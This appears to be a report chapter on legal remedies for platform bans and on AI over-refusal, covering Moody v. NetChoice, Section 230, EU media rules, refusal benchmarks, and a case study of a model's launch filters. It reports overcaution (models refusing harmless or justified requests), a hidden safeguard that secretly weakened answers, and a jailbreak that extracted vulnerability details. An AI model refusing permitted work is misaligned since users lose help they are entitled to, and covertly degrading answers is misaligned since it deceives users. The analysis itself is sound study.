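Two trade associations whose members include the large platforms, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, held in May 2022 that most of SB 7072's restrictions were probably unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld HB 20 that September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, the court held that removing posts because of their viewpoint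 is not protected speech, and compared platforms to "indispensable conduits" for information rather than to newspapers.

The Supreme Court set aside both judgments on 1 July 2024. All nine justices agreed on that result, but only five supported the whole opinion, including Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote it (SCOTUSblog, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*).

Kagan began with older cases about presenting other people's speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it had allowed the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. These cases treat selecting and arranging others' speech as expression. Kagan reasoned that Facebook and YouTube do the same thing when they remove or rank posts in their main feeds under their published standards,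 even if they let most posts through.

The states relied on two precedents that had upheld access requirements. One allowed California to make a shopping centre admit students collecting signatures, and the other allowed Congress to press law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court distinguished these cases because neither the shopping centre nor the law schools were presenting their own collection of speech.

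Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. The Court replied that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", but it did not rule out all must-carry laws. In 1997 it had upheld a federal rule requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Congress had adopted that rule to preserve free broadcast television, not to favour any opinion.

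The Supreme Court did not strike down either state law, because NetChoice and CCIA had brought *facial challenges*, which attack a law as a whole rather than its use against one company. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* explains that a court hearing such a challenge must first identify everything the law covers, then decide whether the number of unconstitutional applications is substantial compared with the number of legitimate ones. The lower courts had concentrated on feeds like Facebook's and had hardly considered whether the laws also covered private messages, email or online marketplaces, where the First Amendment might permit a must-carry requirement.

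The Court also left open what happens when a feed only gives users what their past behaviour suggests they want, without applying any standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that technology might weaken the link between a removal and a human being's choice. (Whether an AI system's refusal counts as protected speech is a related dispute.)

The notice and appeal duties are subject to a different test, which requires the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burden the platforms' expression. The Eleventh Circuit had thought that Florida's explanation rule did, because a platform could owe enormous sums if a court found its reasons not thorough enough. The Fifth Circuit had accepted the Texas version. A well-designed duty to explain removals therefore has a better chance of surviving in the United States than a duty to reverse them.

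### Two unfinished cases

On 18 June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida refused to decide the Florida case without a trial. His *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) called the state's main argument "plainly incorrect". Florida had claimed that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms choose what users see. Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build them into the algorithms, and that the First Amendment covers this mix of human and algorithmic curation. But he thought a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them online longest might have to accept significant regulation.

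Hinkle found that the disputed provisions were unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but NetChoice and CCIA still could not win without a trial. He had ruled in May 2025 that SB 7072 reaches well beyond what people usually call social media. This breadth helps Florida because each additional service the law covers may add a legitimate application to weigh against the unconstitutional ones.

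He was also sceptical of two provisions because of their wording. He wrote that the consistency rule "invites arbitrary enforcement". The rule also conflicts with other parts of the same law that require better treatment for candidates and journalists. The ban on ranking posts by or about candidates is impossible to obey if read literally, since every post in a feed must appear above or below another. Florida said the provision only required chronological order, but its wording does not support that reading.

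The judge set the case for trial without a jury, starting on 8 September 2026 according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*. NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* describes the law as blocked since June 2021. That is true of the carriage duties, but the Eleventh Circuit narrowed the injunction to let some milder provisions stand, including the duty to publish standards, and the parties have followed the narrower version.

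The Texas case has moved more slowly. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court in Austin to establish which services HB 20 covers, how they moderate, and how burdensome it would be to explain each removal. The associations filed a new complaint in August 2025, and by July 2026 the court had not reached a final judgment. HB 20 has been in force for less than three weeks, in May 2022, after the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction and before the Supreme Court restored it.

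### Private power and compelled speech

Supporters of must-carry laws argue that a few companies now control much of public debate. A politician banned from Facebook can start a website, but the voters are on Facebook. Competition does little to restrain the companies, because people stay where their friends and audiences are. Although the German Federal Court of Justice let Facebook set its own speech rules, it accepted that Facebook dominated its market. The German Constitutional Court thought a short-lived ban serious enough to order Facebook to restore Der III. Weg's page before an election.

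Supporters of must-carry laws argue that telephone companies have had to serve everyone for over a century, and nobody thinks they endorse their customers' calls. Readers likewise know that a Facebook post expresses its author's opinion, not Meta's. Supporters also say that platforms are inconsistent, because they deny responsibility for users' posts when sued over them but claim the posts as part of their own expression when a state regulates them. A rule against viewpoint discrimination, supporters add, doesn't require officials to decide which opinions are good. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in *Moody* that the law of common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, might be relevant to platforms.

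Opponents answer that the First Amendment protects private speakers from the state, including large and unpopular ones. NetChoice says that SB 7072 would compel companies to host "even highly objectionable content" that breaks their own rules. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court listed posts that platforms remove but that HB 20 would make them treat the same as posts expressing the opposite view, including posts that support Nazi ideology, glorify rape or encourage teenage self-harm. Most of this is lawful in the United States, so the Texas exception for unlawful speech would not cover it. Some users would leave, and people harassed for their religion or race might stop posting, so a law that adds one person's speech can silence several others.

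Opponents also distrust the legislators. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Moody* warns against replacing a publisher's editorial judgment with the government's, and Florida gave good reason for this fear. Hinkle concluded from the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks that SB 7072 was meant to curb the platforms' supposed liberal bias. A future legislature with different opinions could use the same power.

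The supporters are right about private power, but the telephone analogy works poorly for a feed. A telephone company can connect every call without ranking them, but a feed is hardly usable unless it ranks posts. The analogy is much stronger for private messages and perhaps for access to an account, both of which *Moody* left largely unresolved. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, argued that the must-carry provisions were unconstitutional but that the protection for moderation had limits. This position leaves room for duties to explain decisions and hear appeals, which address mistakes more directly than carriage duties do.

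### Section 230 and the terms of service

Most Americans who sue over a ban lose well before any court considers whether the ban was a mistake. Twitter permanently banned the Canadian writer Meghan Murphy in 2018 over posts about transgender women. She claimed Twitter had changed its rule on hateful conduct without the promised notice and then applied the new rule to her old posts. In January 2021 a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit.

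Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Act was the main reason. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This protects a service that removes a post, as well as one that leaves a post up in the more familiar defamation cases. Deciding whether to withdraw a post is a publisher's decision, and the person who posted it counts as "someone else". A lawsuit to restore a post therefore treats the service as a publisher, and the provision bars the claim. Calling the claim a breach of contract did not help Murphy, because she was still trying to make Twitter publish her posts.

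Section 230(c)(2) also protects a service that restricts material it considers objectionable, but only if it acts in good faith. Platforms prefer to rely on Section 230(c)(1), which has no such condition, so users have no reason to demand internal emails as evidence of bad faith.

Twitter's terms were a second obstacle because they allowed the company to suspend an account at any time "for any or no reason". A German court could strike out such a clause as unfair. American courts usually enforce these clauses, at least where the service is free, so even a repeal of Section 230 would leave many banned users without a claim.

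A specific promise can change this, though few users have an executive's assurances in writing. Twitter banned the journalist Alex Berenson in 2021 over posts about Covid vaccines. Berenson said that a Twitter vice-president had given him personal assurances about his account and that the company had ignored its own five-strike policy. In April 2022 a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit but let the contract claim continue, and Twitter restored the account that summer as part of a settlement.

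Some judges want to narrow Section 230. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, criticises a dissent by Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit that would weaken it. The case was about a different Texas law, which would make platforms monitor and filter material. A narrower Section 230 might help banned users, but it could also make platforms liable for more of what they leave up, which would give them a reason to remove more.

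### The Trump settlements

The most lucrative lawsuits over bans ended without a ruling in the user's favour. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and he sued all three that July. He argued that Democratic politicians had pressed the companies so hard that the bans amounted to government censorship. A federal judge rejected this argument in the Twitter case in May 2022, and Trump appealed.

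By March 2023 all three platforms had let Trump back without a court order. In 2025, after he returned to the presidency, they settled his lawsuits. Meta agreed in January to pay $25 million, X reportedly paid about $10 million in February, and YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million in September. Most of Meta's money was for his presidential library, and most of YouTube's was for a new White House ballroom.

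A settlement sets no precedent, so these payments do not show that the bans were unlawful or that another user could win. The only ruling on the merits had gone against Trump. The companies had good legal defences and had already lifted the bans, but Trump was now president, and his government was suing Meta and Google under competition law and could affect many of the companies' other interests. That pressure explains the sums better than the strength of his claims does, although the companies may also have wanted to end the cases. A banned shopkeeper could make the same legal argument but would not have the same leverage over the companies.

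### Special procedures for the media and political debate

European lawmakers have given certain speakers procedural protections and have mostly avoided ordering platforms to carry speech. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers *very large online platforms* (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). A media outlet can declare to such a platform that it is editorially independent and subject to regulation or recognised professional standards. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending service to it or making its material less visible for breaking the platform's terms. The reply period can be shorter in a crisis.

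The platform may then go ahead anyway. If it does, it must give the outlet's complaint priority. If a platform repeatedly restricts an outlet without good grounds, the outlet can demand talks to find a solution. The 24-hour rule does not apply to illegal content, or to measures the platform takes under its duties to protect children or reduce systemic risks.

A recognised outlet gets a hearing before a restriction takes effect, when the platform can still avoid a mistake about breaking news, while an ordinary user under the Digital Services Act gets one only afterwards. Critics worry that a propaganda outlet could also declare itself independent and gain a day to spread a false story. Platforms can reject doubtful declarations, but this gives them a say in who counts as a journalist.

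The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes similar duties on "Category 1" services, the largest and riskiest ones listed by the regulator Ofcom. Before such a service removes a recognised news publisher's material, it must usually notify the publisher, give reasons and consider its reply. People who post other journalistic material get a fast complaints procedure, and the service must swiftly restore the material if the complaint succeeds. For content "of democratic importance", the service must take free expression into account and treat a wide range of political opinions in the same way, but it can still remove a political post after doing so.

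These duties are much easier to reconcile with a platform's freedom of expression than HB 20 is, but they help the people who arguably need help least. A national newspaper has a website, lawyers and a contact at Meta, while the dermatology teacher must rely on an appeal form. An error about a popular amateur affects many readers at once, as an error about a newspaper does, which weakens the best reason for treating them differently.

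### CasaPound's page

In December 2019 a court in Rome briefly went further, ordering Facebook to restore the page of CasaPound, a neo-fascist party, and the page administrator's account, and to pay €800 for each day of delay. Facebook had closed the page and accounts belonging to party members on 9 September, citing its rules against hate speech and organisations that promote hate, and CasaPound had asked the court for an urgent order.

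The judge reasoned that a party excluded from Facebook is practically excluded from Italian political debate. Because of this special position, Facebook had to respect the constitutional principle of political pluralism, at least until a full trial established that CasaPound had broken the rules. CasaPound could not be held responsible for everything its members posted, and in the judge's view the examples Facebook cited did not justify closing the party's page.

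Later rulings moved away from this reasoning. In February 2020 another judge of the same court refused a similar request by Forza Nuova, also a far-right party, and held that Facebook had been entitled to remove the party's pages because of their hateful content. That April a panel of three judges left the CasaPound order in force, but relied more on the contract between the two sides than on any public role of Facebook's. In December 2022, after the full trial, the Rome court decided for Facebook. It found that CasaPound's posts had broken the hate speech rules the party had agreed to when it opened its page, and that Facebook could therefore close the page.

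## How often AI systems wrongly refuse

Requests that an AI system refuses seldom get the kind of review that the Roman judges could give CasaPound's posts by comparing them with Facebook's rules. Estimates of wrongful refusal therefore come mainly from tests and from the companies' own statements. Reported refusal rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the questions and what the tester counts as a refusal.

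### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Researchers usually test for wrongful refusal with questions that sound dangerous but aren't. A model that reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request will refuse them. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 such prompts for XSTest, published in 2024, including one about Harry Potter's criminal history. Justin Cui and colleagues then used an automated rewriting system to produce 80,000 prompts in ten categories for OR-Bench.

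Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those with the best safety scores also tended to refuse harmless prompts most often. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) gives the correlation between the safety and refusal rankings as 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. This compares different models, so it doesn't prove that a developer can't reduce both unsafe answers and wrongful refusals in the same model. Both test sets are public, so a developer can train a model to pass them.

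Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The simplest method, searching the answers for phrases like "I can't help with that", is fast and repeatable. But Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* that it misses indirect refusals. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a witness statement about a stabbing might instead get a paragraph on how distressing violence can be, which contains none of those phrases.

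Many researchers use a second AI model to classify the first model's answers. Pattison and colleagues had theirs judge whether each answer helped, refused outright, or deflected, meaning that it offered sympathy or general information but the user still couldn't do what they asked about. Two people checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with almost all of them.

### Why test rates differ from everyday rates

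Test questions are harder than everyday ones, usually on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that their error rates don't represent average use. A model that refuses one in ten OR-Bench prompts might refuse far fewer than one in a hundred everyday requests, because most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

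The figures reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 vary widely with the questions asked. *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, published by The Executive Brief, reports Anthropic's statement after the June 2026 launch that the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to the older Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be right because they cover different mixtures of questions.

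An average over sessions also doesn't show which users are affected. If 5% of sessions trigger a safeguard, every user might trigger it once in 20 sessions, or one user in 20 might trigger it every time. The second pattern is closer to what happens when a filter targets particular subjects. For example, a biologist could find Fable 5 useless for work while a novelist never notices the filter.

The reported rate also depends on whether a company counts requests or sessions. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of each other. A user who sends 20 harmless requests in a session then has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The company could correctly report a rate of 1% per request or 18% per session.

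The rarity of harmful requests makes the largest difference. The low cut-off in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. With one harmful request in 1,000, it led to 950 correct blocks and 9,990 wrong ones per million requests. The next table applies the same filter to other proportions of harmful requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks per million requests | Wrong blocks per million requests | Share of blocks that are wrong |
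|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a balanced test | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. In a test where half the requests are harmful, 99% of its blocks are correct, but in traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a blocked user is probably innocent. For even half of the blocks in that traffic to be correct, the company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to a little under 0.1% without missing more harmful requests.

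A block is weak evidence against the person who sent the request, and a company that banned accounts after a single block would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but weaker than they seem, because a toxicologist's questions will trip the same filter every day for the same innocent reason.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish a safety document called a *system card* with each major model, and these documents often discuss over-refusal, the developers' usual term for refusing harmless requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgmental warnings, and that it also handles harmful requests more safely. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responds safely to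 harmful requests.

A stricter refusal boundary usually stops some harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic's system card. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it found that the models had become easier to trick.

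Statements like "among the lowest" let a reader compare models but not estimate how many people a model turns away. They can also leave out the part of the system that does most of the blocking. OpenAI ran its tests of safe answers on the model alone, without the safety classifiers and other safeguards used with it in deployment. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but the company released the model with a classifier that diverted almost every biology question. The reported rates cover only the model's own answers in certain areas, so they don't contradict the classifier's behavior, but a user who read only about those rates would have got the wrong idea of the service.

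The rate can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. An average for all users would be a poor guide to how often the model wrongly refuses someone flagged by mistake.

### Help with breaking unjust rules

Tests like XSTest count a refusal as wrong only if the request is harmless. Pattison and colleagues tested what models do when someone asks for help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve to be followed, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In the control requests, the rule was fair. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the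 user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases in which the rule was bad and in about 96% of the control cases, so they distinguished only slightly between good and bad rules.

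Some of the requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to bypass security systems, and this could have explained the refusals. When the researchers looked at the remaining requests separately, the models still failed to help with 59.6% of them.

GPT-5.4 models helped with 8% to 11% of requests to break bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of requests to break fair rules, so its higher rate came largely from being more permissive in general. In more than half of the cases with a bad rule, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, and they often declined anyway. The figure for how often they discussed this is probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge identified such discussion more often than the human reviewers did.

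The 75.4% figure includes responses that may not be wrongful refusals. Some of the rules are laws, so following the advice could be illegal, and a company may have a policy against giving it. The figure also includes deflections, because the researchers wrote the requests so that only help with breaking the rule counted as help. A model that explained how to challenge a discriminatory housing policy through legal channels was scored the same as one that offered only sympathy, though a real tenant might find the legal explanation more useful than a trick for evading the policy. But many of the rules come from landlords, employers or clubs, and breaking those is often lawful. The result is worrying for these requests, because a model that treats a club's dress code like a criminal statute will turn away people who have a good reason to ask.

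### When stating a legal role makes things worse

Users whose requests are refused often explain why they need the answer. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026, revised version) found that this can make a model more likely to refuse. The researchers tested four small models that a court or law firm can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen 3 8B and Apertus 8B. They used 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, 200 each on violence, sex, harm, illegality and unethical behaviour. They sent each prompt on its own, then again with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court.

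The legal roles led to two to 20 times as many refusals. The increase was statistically significant for every model except Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without any introduction and whose refusal rate changed little. Claiming to work for a supreme court generally led to more refusals than claiming to be a lawyer. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a legal introduction than after a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

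The researchers repeated the test with the supreme court introduction in French and German. Averaging their results over the five categories gives these refusal rates:

| Model | French, without and with the role | German, without and with the role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17%, 46% | 16%, 52% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6%, 13% | 4%, 8% |
| Apertus 8B | 2%, 25% | 2%, 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0%, under 1% | 0%, under 1% |

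Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the effect is much weaker in German than in French. This was clearly true for Apertus, but the effect was slightly stronger in German for Llama. It is safer to conclude that a model's behaviour in one language does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. This could matter in a country like Switzerland, where a French-speaking court clerk using Apertus might get noticeably less help than a German-speaking colleague with the same kind of case.

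They also tested the models on the facts sections of 200 real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, divided into 1,652 paragraphs. Adding the supreme court introduction raised Llama's refusal rate from 19% to 69% in English but only from 26% to 29% in German. It raised Apertus's rate from 1% to 19% in French. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the introduction, so a court could avoid most of the problem by choosing one of them.

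Nobody has explained the effect yet. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that models are already close to refusing prompts about crime, and that a claim of authority is enough to make them refuse. They cite a similar result from David Campbell and colleagues, who found that telling a model that cybersecurity work was explicitly authorised also increased refusals. The four models in the legal study are all small, and large commercial models may react differently. If they react the same way, a notice that invites users to explain their purpose could lead to some users being refused again.

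### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small number of trusted partners could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set a much wider safety margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for those of any earlier model. The company blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

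According to The Executive Brief, some researchers, including the research scientist Mike Famulare, quickly complained that Fable 5's safeguards had stopped their first message. Anthropic's figure of almost 5% of sessions covered every kind of trigger, not just the word "hello" as the Brief's headline suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a switch to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

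Anthropic had expected this. It says that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. Such work is hard to separate from medicine by subject alone. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a classifier that could make this distinction well would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it chose to release Fable 5 with a crude filter and refine the filter afterwards.

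In cybersecurity, the wide margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow kind of answer. If the classifier blocks harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, a weak jailbreak may give an attacker only harmless answers. But this protection also blocks users who make those harmless requests.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also defends the decision, arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the filter, so users who got Opus 5% of the time would realistically have got it 100% of the time otherwise. This is a good argument for launching when Anthropic did. Most blocked users were no worse off than in May, unless they had paid more for a model they couldn't use. The argument weakens with every month that a crude filter stays in place, and it depends on users knowing which model answered them.

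### The hidden safeguard

One safeguard in Fable 5 secretly weakened the model's answers about building advanced AI, so users could not know when it had affected them. It covered work such as designing the systems and chips used to train advanced AI, and its methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

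Anthropic may have weakened a much larger share of the affected organisations' requests than of its traffic overall. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these each sent as many requests as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that develop AI are likely to be heavy users, but it could still have been large enough to spoil an experiment.

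According to Fable 5's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic weakened some answers because the model might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with fewer precautions. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so some of the weakened answers would have gone to people who were breaking the rules. Those were not wrongful refusals as defined here. But a university group studying how to train models more cheaply might not have broken any rule.

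Anthropic backed down two days after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company told Wired it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

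Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that the visible version may block more people by mistake. Even so, a visible block is easier to deal with, because a researcher who sees one can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend a week looking for an error in their own code. Outsiders also had no good way to check whether the hidden safeguard caught few harmless requests. Danny Mekić learned from other people that X had hidden his account, but other people can't alert a user to a weakened answer from an AI model if the answer is private.

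### Suspension and a stricter filter

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The lost access differed from wrongful refusal because Anthropic was responding to a government order, but the episode affected what the model refused afterwards.

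The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards and get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging.

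By Anthropic's account, the extra blocks added little security. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident. But if it is right, programmers got more wrongful refusals so that Fable 5 would withhold something an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic needed the government to lift the controls, and programmers whose debugging requests were blocked had no comparable influence over it.

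### The August correction

Anthropic announced the retrained biology classifier on 7 August, after asking internal and external experts to comment on its new rules. The update also gave doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design that Anthropic still diverted now went to Opus 5. Through a verification programme, Anthropic also gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on some of its models.

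The company's figure of about 85% covers all biology fallbacks in its tests, including justified ones. In the example of a million requests, the filter made 10,940 blocks, and an 85% cut would leave 1,641. If the new filter still caught all 950 harmful requests, it would wrongly block 691 harmless ones instead of 9,990. But the 9,299 blocks removed could also include all 950 harmful requests, and the reduction would still be 85%. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a separate test on harmful requests. Anthropic ran one, but its announcement gave no percentage from it.

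The later Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic widened the safety margin for them. Fable 5's safeguards had produced many false positives at launch. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards still produce fewer than that, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

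## What a person refused or banned by an AI service can claim today

Suppose three people use an AI service without breaking any rules. A nursing student asks how a toxin works, and the model declines to answer. A programmer pays for the strongest model but gets some answers from a weaker one, perhaps without knowing it. A translator loses an account and the work saved in it. The translator can use several of the laws that social media users rely on. The programmer can use mainly consumer law, and the student can use hardly any law at all.

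### Whether a refusal is content moderation

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons, and on some services a right to appeal, when a company moderates content. Article 3, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces, defines content moderation as activities aimed in particular at illegal content or "information incompatible with their terms and conditions". The information must be "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users.

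A model's trained refusal or deliberately weaker answer is probably not content moderation. Unlike an Instagram post, which comes from a user, a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. When the model declines the student's question, the company withholds an answer but leaves the question in the chat.

A safety classifier is a harder case because it may block the student's question before it reaches the model, and the question is something the student provided. Article 3 also covers measures that limit users' ability to provide information, and its examples are not exhaustive. But Article 17 requires a statement of reasons only for particular restrictions, such as hiding what a user has provided or suspending the service "in whole or in part". A lawyer could argue that a blocked request is a very short suspension of part of the service, though that wording fits a week without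 image uploads much better than one unanswered question.

OpenAI uses this category broadly in its own statistics. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it recorded warnings to users as suspensions of the service, and a warning restricts a user less than a blocked request does. But this is weak support for the student, because the Commission's reporting form may have had no better category for warnings.

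The translator is in a much better position, because Article 3 expressly includes "the termination or suspension of a recipient's account". But Article 17 applies only if the company objects to information the user provided. It would cover a ban for uploading malware, but probably not one for opening an account in a country the company doesn't serve.

### Which parts of a chatbot fall under the Act

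Only hosts owe a statement of reasons, and only online platforms owe an appeal and outside review, so a user must also show that the AI service is a host or a platform. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models are not hosts, because the model produces the text that users request. The EU's Court of Justice had held that a company can lose its status as a host by promoting its users' content, and writing the content goes further than promoting it.

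Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for ChatGPT's answers but not for what users put in. ChatGPT saves prompts so that people can return to a conversation, and Lorente and Gardhouse treat using ChatGPT as an implied request to store them. This is debatable, since someone who asks a question may not care whether the company keeps it. The argument is much stronger for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Their makers deliberately store them with OpenAI and can publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs, but not private prompts, make ChatGPT an online platform.

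A person whose custom GPT OpenAI wrongly removes is the AI user most like a social media user, because the removed item came from the user, was public, and can go back online. Article 3 exempts some minor features that cannot work without the main service from the platform rules, and OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs are such a feature of ChatGPT. However, its report for 2025 lists the GPT catalogue among the services covered, together with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The report also follows Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms. In it, OpenAI tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify which ones.

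Anthropic sees a narrower role for the Act. Its overview for May to December 2025 describes model training as "safety-by-design", separate from the content moderation it reports under the Act. The overview does include blocked web addresses and measures against accounts when it describes how the company complies. On this view, the student has no claim under the Act, but the translator may have one. However, a company's own classification does not bind a court or a regulator.

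A ban can also affect several parts of a service. Suppose OpenAI bans the translator over private chats. If OpenAI only hosts those chats, the Act lets the translator demand reasons but not an appeal. But the ban also shuts the translator out of the GPT catalogue, which is probably a platform. It is an open question whether losing access to the catalogue is enough to give the translator appeal rights.

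### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine*, the Digital Services Act's category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to the end of September.

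The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that this wording covers a chatbot that summarises what it finds, and noted that no court had yet applied it to generative AI. The Commission later agreed and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a reason the Commission did not call it a platform. That label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's material, for which a host is often not liable.

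From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the service, take reasonable measures against them, pay for an independent audit every year and give regulators data on request. It risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it breaks these rules.

None of this gives the student an appeal. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, and a search engine's size does not make it an online platform. OpenAI must examine how its service affects people's fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, but a user cannot use that duty to make the company reconsider an individual refusal.

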